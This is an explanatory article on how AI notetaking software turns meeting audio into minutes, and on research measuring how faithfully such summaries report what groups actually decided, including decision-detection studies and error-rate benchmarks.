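# Faithfulness of AI-generated meeting minutes to what a group actually decided

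## What are minutes for, and how does software write them?

Minutes are the official written account of a meeting. A secretary or clerk usually drafts them, and the body that met approves them, most often early in its next meeting. Boards, councils and clubs keep minutes so that absent members can find out what happened and nobody has to argue from memory about what the group agreed. Minutes also carry legal weight. USENIX's *Comments on Legal Requirements for Meeting Minutes* advises drafting them on the assumption that an investigator or the other side in a lawsuit may read them.

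AI notetakers, which are applications or devices that record, transcribe and summarize conversations, now do part of the drafting of minutes. According to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), they can deliver key points and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long video call. Whether that list matches what the group decided depends partly on how the software builds it and partly on what sort of record the reader takes it to be.

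### Four kinds of record

A transcript is the word-for-word text of what people said, now usually produced by speech recognition. A recap is an informal summary circulated after the meeting, with no official standing. Draft minutes are any account, written by a person or a machine, that the body has not yet approved. Minutes of record are the version it has approved, even if the wording is identical to the draft. A polished machine summary with a "Decisions" heading is therefore a recap, or at most a draft if the secretary submits it as one.

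The Oregon Public Records Advisory Committee published the minutes and full transcript of one meeting in a single document, which shows how the two differ. The minutes record that Mark Landauer moved to call one meeting in early October and another in mid-December, that Molly Woon seconded, and that the motion carried unanimously. The transcript begins with an official telling members, for their information, that he has found the answer to a question asked at the previous meeting.

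The minutes are so short by convention. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, tells secretaries to record mainly "what was done at the meeting, not what was said by the members". The City of Madison's *Point of Order*, a memo from the city attorney to people who take committee minutes, lists what that leaves: the type of meeting, the name of the body, the date and place, who chaired, each main motion and its outcome, points of order, and the time of adjournment. Madison adds the names of the mover and seconder, the method of voting, and who attended, which shows whether enough members were there for the vote to count. The list deliberately omits the debate. The attorney argues that a minute-taker who is not a stenographer will catch only some of it and have to select, and that people will then disagree about what somebody said.

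A North Carolina court accepted very thin minutes on this basis. The minutes of two closed sessions noted only that "discussion" had taken place, and the court held that they met the state's "full and accurate" standard (UNC School of Government, 2019). Practice varies, however. Jurassic Parliament, which publishes guidelines for local councils, recommends minutes that list only actions. It also describes a style that summarizes the discussion without naming speakers, and advises against detailed "he said, she said" minutes as generally a waste of time.

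Notetaking software starts with everything people said and has to work out from that what they did. Much of what it produces is material that Robert's Rules leaves out. Microsoft, for example, describes its Copilot assistant as summarizing the main discussion points, "including who spoke and what they said".

Most workplace meetings have no motions or seconders, but their shared record does a similar job to formal minutes. Whittaker, Laban and Tucker (2005), in *Analysing Meeting Records*, studied how people at work record their meetings and found two types of record. Personal notes were reminders, full of context that mattered to the person who wrote them. Public records were "a collectively negotiated contract of decisions and commitments". A software recap that arrives seconds after the call looks like a public record, but nobody has negotiated its text.

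Designers of recaps also aim to capture more than decisions. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023) define a recap as a way to capture a meeting's knowledge, decisions and action items for people to go through later. (An action item is a task agreed at the meeting, with an assignee, the person who will do it.) They built a short list of highlights for people who want outcomes, and a chronological account in chapters for people who want to know how the discussion went. Only the list of highlights resembles minutes in the Robert's Rules sense.

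### From sound to a list of decisions

Most notetakers work as a chain of steps, each of which receives only the output of the step before it. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example. The researchers, who work at the notetaking company Otter.ai, built it from commercial models to test those models on simulated meetings.

**Recording.** The software first needs a recording of the meeting's audio. On a video call, each remote voice arrives through its own account, so the platform can label it from the start. A single microphone in a meeting room records all the voices mixed together. Only the audio goes on to the next step, which leaves out nods and raised hands.

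**Speech recognition** software turns the audio into timestamped words. It gets most ordinary words right but has more trouble with names, numbers and jargon. In one of the OSynth meetings, the software transcribed "pacs.008", an identifier from a standard for payment messages, as "PAX eight". The audio alone wasn't enough to correct this error, and the system recovered the right term only when it also had the project's documents.

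**Diarization** splits the recording into stretches by speaker, because a transcript is not much use for minutes until it shows where one speaker stops and the next begins. The speakers' names aren't known yet, so they are labeled "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Some models do this and speech recognition in one pass. Diarization is difficult in meetings because people interrupt and talk over each other. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 systems from nine teams that competed at transcribing conversations recorded from across a room. All the best systems made a first pass to find the voices, then went back over the recording to look for each voice in turn. If the first pass counts the wrong number of people, the later steps compound the mistake.

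**Naming the speakers.** Next the software replaces "Speaker 2" with a person's name. The usual method needs a sample of each voice. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which everyone gives their name and a few seconds of speech at the start. The software then converts each stretch of the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that characterizes the sound of a voice, and uses it to match the stretch to a person. Without samples, the software has to pick up names from the conversation, and it can get them wrong. One participant in OSynth came out as "Bevan" when the software had only the audio, as "Devin" when it also had its own notes from earlier meetings, and as Devon Ashby, the correct name, only when it had voice samples and the organization's own documents. Microsoft warns that in a shared room without speaker recognition,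 its AI notes attribute what people say to the room.

Speaker attribution means attaching a statement, an opinion or a task to a named person. The software does this first here and again when it writes the summary, where "I can do that" has to become "so-and-so will do that". Rennard, Shang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* that replacing "I" and "you" with names requires knowing who is speaking and to whom, which gets harder with each extra person in the room.

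**Summarizing.** A language model now receives the transcript with names in it, perhaps along with slides, emails or the meeting chat, and writes a much shorter text. For the AMI corpus, a research collection of meetings in which volunteers play a team designing a remote control, Rennard and colleagues report an average of 4,757 tokens (words or pieces of words) per transcript and 322 per human-written summary. The summaries are about one-fifteenth as long as the transcripts, so writing one is mostly a matter of choosing what to include.

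Asthana and colleagues built a system whose choice of what to include is easy to follow. One model labels each utterance "key-point", "action-item" or neither, using a little of the surrounding talk as context. A second model rewrites the labelled utterances as short summaries. The first model's input is 106 tokens long, perhaps eighty words, so an objection raised ten minutes later can't affect how it labels the original proposal. Newer pipelines such as the one in OSynth prompt a large language model to write the summary, the action items and an outline. This presumably removes the narrow window, but without the labels it is harder to see why a given line made it into the summary.

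In the last step, the software sorts the result under headings. Such headings are older than the products. The people who wrote summaries for AMI used Abstract, Decision, Problems and Actions, and could leave a heading empty if nothing in the meeting fit it. Google Meet's notes use Summary, Decisions, Next steps and Details. According to Google's *New ways to customize AI-generated meeting notes* (2026), each item under Decisions has also had a status since April 2026, which can be Aligned, Needs further discussion, Disagreed or Shelved. An item under Decisions may therefore be something the group did not decide, and a reader who skips the status will mistake it for a decision.

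The software then shares the finished document. Google Meet, for example, attaches it to the calendar event and emails the organizer a link. Google's help pages warn that a summary can be incomplete or inaccurate. They list a breach of the usage policy, a bad connection and a meeting that was too short as causes, but not a misunderstanding of the conversation. Some designs add human review at this point. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, the meeting's convener revises the text for accuracy and completeness, which can happen only after the meeting.

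Language models can often write a good summary from a bad transcript. Cornell and colleagues had them summarize the competing systems' transcripts of office meetings. Some transcripts with error rates above 50%, counting words given to the wrong speaker, led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, which had error rates of around 11%. The meetings were only about six minutes long, so the result may not carry over to a two-hour board meeting. Still, language models are very good at smoothing over transcript errors, so fluent minutes are poor evidence that the earlier steps went well.

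### Faithful to the transcript, wrong about the decision

Take an invented meeting of four people. Dana, who is in the chair, asks: "So we go with the new supplier from March?" Tom says: "Sounds good, I can sort the contract." Mei says: "Only if the security review clears." Luis, who is on the phone, says: "I'm not convinced on price, but I won't block it." Dana says: "OK, let's come back to price next week." The machine's draft, also invented, reads:

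> The team decided to switch supplier in March. Dana will handle the contract.

To check such a draft, researchers first break it into atomic facts, which are short claims that a reader can check separately. The draft above contains at least three: the team decided to switch supplier, the switch is to happen in March, and Dana will handle the contract. Researchers split the draft this way because a single sentence can contain both correct and incorrect claims.

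Two scores follow from this. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, define them roughly so:

- **Faithfulness** is the number of atomic facts in the summary that the conversation supports, divided by the number of atomic facts in the summary.
- **Completeness** is the number of the conversation's key facts that the summary contains, divided by the number of key facts in the conversation.

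A summary that consists of one true sentence is perfectly faithful but leaves out almost everything. A full transcript would score well on both faithfulness and completeness, which is why *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) and Zhou and colleagues also score conciseness. Completeness scores are less reliable than faithfulness scores because someone has to decide which facts are key. Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose the key facts, then gave human experts the ones it flagged as uncertain. On those facts, the experts' agreement was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

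Both scores give every fact equal weight, so neither specifically measures whether a summary reports decisions correctly. If a summary contains twenty atomic facts and the meeting supports nineteen, its faithfulness is 95%, whether the unsupported fact concerns the colour of a slide or the one thing the group met to settle. A summary can also score 100% if it accurately reports a proposal and the arguments for it but omits that the group turned it down.

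A decision often isn't contained in any one line. Rennard and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation among the remote-control team. The project manager asks what colour the removable cover should be, the industrial designer suggests raspberry, lime, blueberry and black, two colleagues like the idea, and the manager says, "OK. Let's go with that." A reader needs both the designer's suggestion and the manager's reply to know what the group decided. If the two colleagues had argued for a different set of colours, the manager might have meant those instead, using the same words. A summary that matched "let's go with that" to the wrong proposal would misreport the decision, even though people really said everything in it.

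Later lines in a transcript can also correct earlier ones. On January 29, 2026, the chair of the Oregon Public Records Advisory Committee opened what she called its annual meeting. A little over twenty seconds later, a colleague told her that it was a regular meeting, and she accepted the correction. Both statements are in the automatic transcript. A summary that reported the opening of the annual meeting could cite a supporting line but would be wrong about the kind of meeting, which is the first item on Madison's list of what minutes should contain. A careful checker who reads on will catch this error, but it is harder to catch one when the correction comes half an hour later or in the chat.

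The transcript is only the software's version of the meeting. Strictly, a summary is faithful if the meeting supports its claims, but checkers usually compare it with the transcript. If the speech recognizer drops a "not" or attributes one person's promise to another, a summary that repeats the mistake will still match the transcript.

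## When has a group decided something, and can a machine tell?

Checking a summary against a meeting requires knowing what the group decided, and people use that phrase for three different things:

- what the group **adopted** by a formal act, such as a vote;
- what the **words** of the discussion support, as a careful outsider would read them;
- what the participants **understood** themselves to have agreed.

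These often coincide. Somebody moves that the club buy a new boiler, the members vote for it, the chair announces the result, and everyone goes home believing that the club is buying one. When these differ, a summary can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Adopted, said and understood

Suppose every speaker at a committee meeting supports a proposal, but the chair closes the meeting without a vote. If the committee's rules require a vote, it has adopted nothing, and minutes that report a decision are wrong, even though anyone reading the transcript would conclude that the committee wants to go ahead. Or suppose a board votes to approve a budget "as amended" while two members have different amendments in mind. The board has adopted a budget whose text the secretary can look up, but those two members will act on different versions until somebody notices.

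Minutes of record mainly report what the body adopted. Most workplace meetings adopt nothing formally, so a recap can only report what the words support or what people understood, and these can differ even when the conversation sounds clear. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging a system. The engineer agrees and spends the week on PyTorch, the modern version, but the lead meant an old version that the client still uses. A summary saying that the engineer will learn Torch would match what was said but miss that the two understood it differently.

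In *Automatic Prediction of Consistency among Team Members' Understanding of Group Decisions*, Kim and Shah measured how often people came away from the AMI remote-control meetings with different accounts of what they had decided. After each meeting, the four volunteers separately wrote down the team's decisions, and two annotators compared the accounts topic by topic. On 47 of 140 topics, at least one person's account differed from the others'. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa. Some of the differences may reflect hasty writing rather than misunderstanding, and the volunteers had no stake in the product. Still, they wrote their accounts right after the meeting, and on about a third of the topics they had no single shared understanding for a summary to match.

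Liu and colleagues also looked for unvoiced disagreements, in 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. Three language models each used the transcripts to write multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. The participants answered separately, and where their answers differed, they judged whether the question had exposed a genuine disagreement that nobody had voiced. Questions from the best model, which the researchers had trained for the purpose, exposed an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting. The three models' questions together exposed 87 distinct ones, or nearly five per meeting. The participants accepted nearly all of the differences as real, although not all 87 concerned a decision, and a pointed question can create a disagreement on a matter that nobody had thought about until then.

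### What silence counts for

Formal procedure often treats silence as agreement. Under Robert's Rules, a chair can say that a motion will be adopted if no one objects, pause, and declare it adopted. This is called unanimous consent, and one objection forces a formal vote. The result is as binding as a vote, but the only words in the transcript are the chair's. On small matters, the chair can assume consent without asking. For example, if a speaker runs over time and the members are plainly absorbed, the chair can let the speaker finish, and the transcript will contain no trace of the decision.

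A motion can pass by unanimous consent even when some members oppose it, because members who think opposition is useless may let it through. A draft that turns "without objection" into "the board unanimously supported the motion" gets the decision right but adds an unsupported claim about what the members thought.

Where no procedure applies, whoever interprets the meeting has to choose what silence means, and that choice can greatly change the result. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in an online chat. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. In the same chats, 24% of the groups ended in full consensus if a silent member's last recorded answer counts, and 57% did if silent members don't count. Among the 45 groups in which everyone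 posted something, 51% reached consensus, so it would be wrong to assume either that silent members usually agree or that every silence is dissent.

A transcript can show silence where someone responded with a gesture. In a passage that Kim and Shah reproduce, the remote-control team discusses whether the device should beep when somebody loses it, and one member responds to the idea only with a nod. The AMI researchers had video and annotated the nods, but an audio notetaker would have missed this one.

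Spoken agreement isn't a very dependable signal either. In *Learning About Meetings*, Kim and Rudin (2013) trained software to identify which roughly five-minute stretches of 95 AMI meetings contained decisions, using only counts of how often people suggested, asked, accepted and so on. Given one stretch with a decision and one without, the best models ranked them correctly about 87% of the time. The decision stretches stood out because people asked for and gave a lot of information but rarely accepted or rejected anything explicitly. Kim and Rudin guess that by this point the group has narrowed its options and is checking that the remaining one will work. "Yeah" and "okay" occur throughout a meeting, so they are useful evidence only if one can tell what they are replying to.

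### Why one sentence is rarely enough

The exchange about the removable cover, which Rennard and colleagues invented for their survey, is about as simple as a group decision gets, yet no single line contains the whole decision. The manager's "Let's go with that" shows that the team has decided something, but what it decided is in the designer's list of colours, three turns earlier.

Real discussions are messier. *Summarizing Decisions in Spoken Meetings* (Wang and Cardie, 2011) shows part of an AMI meeting in which the team is settling four things more or less at once. The decision that the remote will have a screen and a spinning wheel rests on three remarks by three different people, with talk of rubber, curved cases and vegetable colours in between. One of those remarks is that the spinning wheel is "definitely very now", which few readers would take for part of a decision on its own.

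The lines that seem to be about a decision can also omit part of it. In another AMI meeting, the human-written summary of one decision lists a power button, volume buttons, channel presets and a menu button for the remote. Wang and Cardie (2012), in *Unsupervised Topic Modeling Approaches to Decision Summarization in Spoken Meetings*, found that the power button appeared in none of the utterances that annotators had linked to that decision, though somebody had mentioned it earlier. A summarizer that looks for plans and commitments could also easily miss a decision not to do something, such as one AMI team's conclusion that it needn't worry about a feature for finding a lost remote.

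### Teaching software to find decisions

Since at least 2007, researchers have worked on decision detection, the task of finding where in a transcript a group decides something. Most used the AMI meetings. They first had to ask people to mark the decisions, and how they asked mattered about as much as the software.

Hsueh and Moore (2007), in *What Decisions Have You Made*, used 50 AMI meetings, divided into about 37,400 dialogue acts (stretches of speech that each do one job, such as asking or suggesting). Judging whether a remark bears on a decision is hard without knowing what the decisions were, so annotators first wrote a summary of what the team had decided. Three other annotators then picked out roughly the tenth of the dialogue acts that best summarized the whole meeting, and linked each of these to any decision it supported. This produced about four decisions per meeting and 554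 decision-related dialogue acts in all, or 1.4% of the total. Agreement between annotators was moderate to good, with kappa ranging from 0.5 to 0.8.

Hsueh and Moore then trained a classifier on the words, the speaker's tone and timing, the surrounding dialogue acts and the topic. Some of the patterns are intuitive. People reaching a decision used "we" more than "I" or "you", and seldom said "I don't know". Four-fifths of the discussions of costing contained a decision, and none of the discussions of market trends did. The classifier scored 0.62 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that get flagged) on a scale from 0 to 1. But it had to choose only among the dialogue acts that people had already picked as worth summarizing. When Hsueh and Moore (2007), in *Automatic Decision Detection in Meeting Speech*,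 ran the method on whole transcripts, F1 on unseen meetings fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 for most versions, even with credit for anything within twenty seconds of the right place. (Later papers cite the result as 0.35.)

Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, thought that a single label was too crude, because different remarks contribute to a decision in different ways. They used four labels:

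- **issue**, for a remark that raises the question;
- **proposal**, for one that puts forward what the group goes on to adopt;
- **restatement**, for one that confirms or sums up what the group has adopted;
- **agreement**, for one that accepts it.

Their example comes from an AMI discussion of how to power the remote. "Are we going to have a backup?" raises the issue. "I think maybe we could just go for the kinetic energy" is the proposal, several people say "yeah", and "Okay, fully kinetic energy" is both a restatement and an agreement.

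Two of the researchers labeled 17 meetings this way. On the two meetings they both labeled, kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 and was lowest for the agreement label. Their software first labeled individual remarks, using a separate classifier for each label, and then another classifier detected patterns of labels over about 25 utterances. It scored 0.58 on finding the half-minute windows that contained decision discussions, compared with 0.50 for a classifier that treated all the labels as one. The score dropped to 0.52 without the agreement label, so a "yeah" near a proposal does help identify these discussions. The system found 88% of the right windows, but more than half of the windows it flagged were false alarms.

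Fernández and colleagues compared their labels with Hsueh and Moore's for the same 17 meetings. Only 12.22% of the utterances that Fernández and colleagues had tagged were also decision-related in Hsueh and Moore's annotations, and kappa was negative, meaning that agreement was worse than chance. Much of this is due to definitions, because Hsueh and Moore's labels could apply only to remarks that someone had chosen for a summary, which leaves out replies like "yeah". Yet even for proposals and restatements, which carry the content of a decision, the overlap was only about 32%, and Fernández and colleagues attributed part of the remaining gap to disagreement about where the team was making decisions. Annotators can agree fairly well when they share guidelines, but here two reasonable sets of guidelines led them to label mostly different utterances in the same meetings.

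Bui, Frampton and colleagues (2009), in *Extracting decisions from multi-party dialogue using directed graphical models and semantic similarity*, reused the 17 meetings, the four labels and the annotations, so the human agreement is the same. They replaced the classifiers with models that can represent how one remark depends on another, and added a simple rule that a decision discussion starts with an issue and contains at least one proposal or restatement. This scored 0.55, close to the earlier 0.58, without using the words spoken. The features it used included the length of a remark, its place in the meeting, its tone, and a human's label for the kind of remark it was. Software can apparently detect some of the structure of a decision discussion without information about what was decided.

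Bui and colleagues also had people mark the phrases that belonged in a summary of each decision, and told them to leave out the speaker's attitude. From "I was thinking kind of just for the volume", the annotators kept "just for the volume". That is sensible if the team later adopted the idea, but it also means the software was expected to turn a tentative statement into a firm one.

Wang and Cardie skipped detection and tested how well software could summarize decisions when given the relevant utterances. They used 129 AMI meetings and took the corpus's existing labels and decision summaries as correct. Their software grouped the utterances by decision, then selected the most informative utterances or words from each group. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a machine's summary shares with a human's. When the utterances were correctly grouped, the best method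 scored 0.44, against an upper bound of 0.53 for summaries built from those utterances. A cruder method, which used the longest utterance in each group as the summary, scored 0.35 with the correct grouping and 0.22 when the software did the grouping. Grouping the utterances was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

*Meeting Decision Tracker* (2022) used Japanese business conversations instead of the AMI meetings. Three annotators labeled each utterance as a decision or not, using a shared list of typical phrases, such as "I decided to" and "I have to", to keep their labels consistent. The list does this by tying decisions to particular wordings. However, "I have to" may introduce a personal chore, and a group that decides by not objecting uses none of the listed phrases.

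All of the AMI results come from meetings that last about half an hour and follow a scenario that requires decisions. According to Kim and Shah, the teams made all of these decisions by consensus. There are no votes, and nobody keeps up an objection past the end of the discussion, so the results don't show how well a system would handle a contentious board meeting.

### Few tests of current models

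The scores above come mostly from small classifiers built between 2007 and 2009, so they are a poor guide to what a current language model can do. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether language models can tell if a real meeting reached a decision, though several come close.

Porada and colleagues score the recovery of names, numbers and technical terms, the attribution of statements to speakers, and whether each action item goes to the right person and describes the commitment fully. They do not score decisions. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports on a minute-writing competition. In a task added that year, systems answer questions about a meeting from its transcript, with the questions drawn from a set of 271. A system that did well on this task would be good at finding information in a long transcript, which is necessary for reporting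 decisions but not the same as judging whether one occurred.

*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a language model with a research assistant at listing the issues raised in local government meetings. The model found 76.7% of the assistant's issues, and 77.9% of the issues it listed matched one of the assistant's. Half of the issues counted as missed came from Compton, where the assistant had listed each public comment as a separate issue and the model had grouped the comments by topic. The researchers consider both approaches legitimate. If people can reasonably differ over what counts as one issue, a test of decisions will face that problem and others.

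Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Common Ground*, found that language models can reliably detect agreement in a discussion. But the discussions were between simulated participants, who probably make agreement easier to detect because they agree and speak up more readily than people do. Shao replayed the puzzle groups with language models in place of the people, starting each one from a real participant's initial answer. In the groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached consensus, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated ones, depending on the model's settings. The simulated participants also hardly ever stayed silent.

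It is harder to detect what participants privately understood. Liu and colleagues wrote 300 test dialogues containing hidden disagreements and asked nine language models to list them. The best model had an F1 score of 33.8%. When the models could instead write questions for the simulated participants to answer, the best score was 49.5%. The researchers then gave three of the models the participants' private goals and assumptions. The two strongest rose to 82%, and the smallest rose from 28% to 76%. Most of the shortfall was therefore due to missing information, which a better model reading the same transcript would still have to guess, though it might guess more accurately.

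### Two careful readings of the supplier meeting

The invented supplier meeting shows why a better benchmark would be hard to build. Under Fernández and colleagues' scheme, Dana's opening question ("So we go with the new supplier from March?") counts as both raising the issue and proposing a resolution. Tom's "Sounds good" is agreement. No label fits well for Mei's "Only if the security review clears" or for Luis's remark that he isn't convinced on price but won't block it. The researchers mentioned adding a label for disagreement as future work, but Luis isn't exactly disagreeing, and Mei is agreeing to something slightly different from what Dana proposed. Dana's closing "OK" might accept the outcome or might just end the topic.

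One careful reader could say that the team decided. Somebody accepted the proposal and offered to do the work, the team can check the only condition, and the one doubter explicitly stood aside. On this reading, the team will switch in March if the security review clears, and next week's discussion of price is only about terms.

Another could say that it didn't. Dana asked a question and never stated an answer. Price is a main reason for choosing one supplier over another, and the team has put it on next week's agenda. On this reading, the switch has support but is still open.

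Neither reader has misheard or overlooked anything, and the labels can't resolve their disagreement, because a reader has to judge whether the team decided something before applying them. Fernández and colleagues define a proposal as a remark that proposes the decision the group adopts, so a reader who thinks the team adopted nothing can't label Dana's question as a proposal. Hsueh and Moore's procedure works the same way: if the first annotator leaves the switch out of the list of decisions, no line in the conversation is decision-related. For each meeting, Hsueh and Moore chose one annotator's labels at random to serve as the correct answer. If the supplier meeting had been among their fifty, whether a model got it right could have depended on whose labels were chosen. The machine's draft is wrong on either reading, because it reports a switch in March with no condition attached.

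Asking the participants would help more than rereading the transcript. Somebody could ask each of the four separately whether Tom signs the contract if the security review clears and price is still unsettled. If they all say yes, the team had an understanding, whatever the transcript looks like, but if Tom says yes and Luis says no, it didn't. It would have been easier still for Dana to state the outcome as she understood it during the meeting and wait for objections, or for the team to agree on the wording of the minute before moving on, as Quaker meetings do.

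## How often are AI meeting summaries wrong, and in which ways?

In a study of 28 models that summarized meetings from transcripts, the transcripts supported about 98% of what GPT-5 wrote, and its summaries left out about a fifth of the key points. Neither figure is very useful unless the reader also knows what counts as an error and how many claims a summary makes.

### Kinds of error

People who check summaries usually work from a list of error types. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, used nine for meetings. Three of these (repetition, incoherence and bad language) concern the writing itself, and an annotator can spot them without the transcript. The other six require a comparison with what people said. In the invented supplier meeting, they would look like this:

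- **Omission.** The draft doesn't mention that the team will come back to price next week. Kirstein and colleagues call this total omission. Partial omission means that the summary covers a topic but drops an important detail, such as Mei's security review.
- **Hallucination.** The summary contradicts the transcript ("the team will switch in May") or adds something with no basis in it ("Mei has started the security review").
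- **Wrong attribution.** "Dana will handle the contract", when it was Tom who offered. Kirstein and colleagues count this as a coreference error, along with other references to the wrong person or thing.
- **Wrong order.** "Mei asked for a security review, and Tom said that sounded good." Both remarks are real, but Tom spoke first, so the sentence has him accepting a condition he hadn't heard yet.
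- **Irrelevance.** Two sentences about Luis's bad phone line, if the four had happened to talk about it.

Wrong reasoning is another common type of error, though it isn't on that list. For example, a summary might say "The team is switching supplier to save money" when nobody gave a reason for the switch. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for explanations that the summarizer added.

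The types overlap. A draft that drops Mei's condition has both a partial omission and certainty inflation, which means rewriting a tentative or conditional statement as a firm one. Kirstein and colleagues' example of partial omission also has both faults. Somebody proposes a 50% larger marketing budget for Europe, and the summary says that the committee agreed to increase the budget. The accompanying explanation mentions the missing percentage and region, but not the agreement, which appears nowhere in the transcript. Checkers in other fields are sometimes stricter about this. The list for financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has separate entries for a dropped qualifier and a dropped "not", and both would be useful for minutes.

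### Error counts for older summaries

Kirstein and colleagues applied their nine types to 200 summaries of product-design, academic and parliamentary meetings. They named the result QMSum Mistake. At least three annotators checked each summary. The share of summaries with each error can be read off from the accuracy of a baseline that answers "yes, there is an error" every time:

| Error type | Share of the 200 summaries |
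|---|---|
| Total omission | 81% |
| Partial omission | 79% |
| Hallucination | 62% |
| Irrelevance | 51% |
| Repetition | 48.5% |
| Wrong order or structure | 47% |
| Bad language | 43% |
| Incoherence | 39% |
| Wrong attribution or reference | 19% |

These numbers come from models that are now outdated. GPT-3.5 was the best known of the five that wrote the summaries, and Kirstein and colleagues included three even older models partly because they make severe mistakes. One of these wrote that the industrial designer "introduced the group as the project manager". The 200 summaries include 31 error-free ones added as controls, so the percentages don't estimate how often any product failed. The models could write at most 200 tokens, and the summaries average 117 words for meetings of about 9,000 words, so an annotator could nearly always find something important that was missing.

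The ranking of the errors is more informative than their percentages. Omission is the most common, followed by hallucination, and wrong attribution is much rarer. Wrong attribution may be rare simply because summaries that repeatedly use phrases like "the team discussed" name few people, which leaves few chances to name the wrong one.

Ramnath and colleagues had a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarize 192 short chats between a person and an AI assistant. These aren't meetings, but two annotators checked each summary for each error type, which gives a direct count of summaries with errors. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries, although the summaries were only two to nine sentences long. Their strict definition of hallucination included, for example, turns reported in the wrong order and a question rewritten as a statement. Invented material mostly came at the end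 of a summary, perhaps because models tend to add a concluding thought there. The summaries most often missed turns in the middle of the conversation.

### OmniCSEval

The largest recent study is OmniCSEval, the benchmark behind Zhou and colleagues' definitions of faithfulness and completeness. It has 1,800 conversations from 13 existing datasets, with 300 each of everyday chats, media interviews, screenplays, customer service calls, medical consultations and meetings. Zhou and colleagues gave 28 models the same one-line instruction to summarize each conversation, producing 50,400 summaries. They then used other models to check whether the conversation supported the facts in each summary and whether the summary included the facts in the conversation.

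The first check goes from the conversation to the summary. Each conversation has a list of N key facts, f₁ to f_N, and a checking model looks for a sentence in the summary that supports each one:

> Completeness = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[some sentence in the summary supports fᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The second check goes the other way. The checking model splits the summary into K atomic facts, a₁ to a_K, and compares each one with the conversation:

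> Faithfulness = (1/K) × Σₖ 1[the conversation supports aₖ]

Splitting a summary into atomic facts can introduce errors, so Zhou and colleagues had three other models check that each fact was in the summary. They discarded the 0.22% of facts that at least two models rejected. They also scored conciseness, the share of a summary's sentences that support at least one key fact.

The 300 meetings average about 10,000 tokens and eight speakers. They include 75 from city councils, 70 from product design, 50 from academic groups and 30 from parliamentary committees. The other 75 are earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Participants don't make decisions on these calls, so a quarter of the sample has little to do with minutes.

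These are the meeting scores for eight of the models, in percent. Reasoning models are those that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning? | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 80.7 | 63.6 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 61.6 | 63.2 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | yes | 55.0 | 71.5 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | no | 41.9 | 62.3 | 96.7 |
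| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 53.9 | 74.4 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 34.2 | 58.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o | no | 36.5 | 56.0 | 97.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | no | 19.2 | 49.9 | 96.9 |

Across all 28 models, faithfulness on meetings ranged from 92.6% to 98.2%, and completeness from 19.2% to 80.7%. One small model's summaries included less than a fifth of the key points but were still almost 97% faithful. The models differ least in faithfulness, so a vendor that advertises only that measure gives buyers little basis for comparing its summaries with others.

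### Why reasoning helped with only one of the two

The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs in the table are the cleanest comparison, because each sets a reasoning model beside a similar model that doesn't reason. Reasoning added 20 points of completeness for DeepSeek and 13 for Qwen, while faithfulness fell slightly in both. The checking model is too imperfect for a half-point gap to mean much, but there is no sign of a gain. A larger share of the reasoning models' sentences also contained a key fact, so they didn't cover more key facts merely by writing more.

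Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model pick out what matters and filter out the rest, but also raises the risk of hallucination. They didn't test why. One plausible explanation is that the two scores depend on different skills. To find the key points of a long meeting, a model has to compare passages that are far apart and work out which ones mattered in the end, and intermediate steps help it do that. Restating a single passage correctly is much easier, and the models without reasoning already did so about 97% of the time.

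Intermediate steps also give a model more chances to draw its own conclusions. If it infers along the way that Dana's "OK" probably settled the matter, it may leave out the "probably" in the summary. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5-nano used the most thinking tokens of any model tested but ranked in the middle or lower on conciseness and faithfulness.

### What 98.2% means for one document

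A secretary doesn't circulate an average. What matters in practice is the chance that this week's summary contains something false. If a summary has K atomic facts, the conversation supports each with probability p, and the errors are independent, then:

> Chance of at least one unsupported fact = 1 − pᴷ

Zhou and colleagues' 50,400 summaries contained about 1.1 million atomic facts, or roughly 22 each. If each fact in a GPT-5 meeting summary has a 98.2% chance of being supported, the model's score on meetings, and errors are independent, about one summary in three would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.982²² = 0.33).

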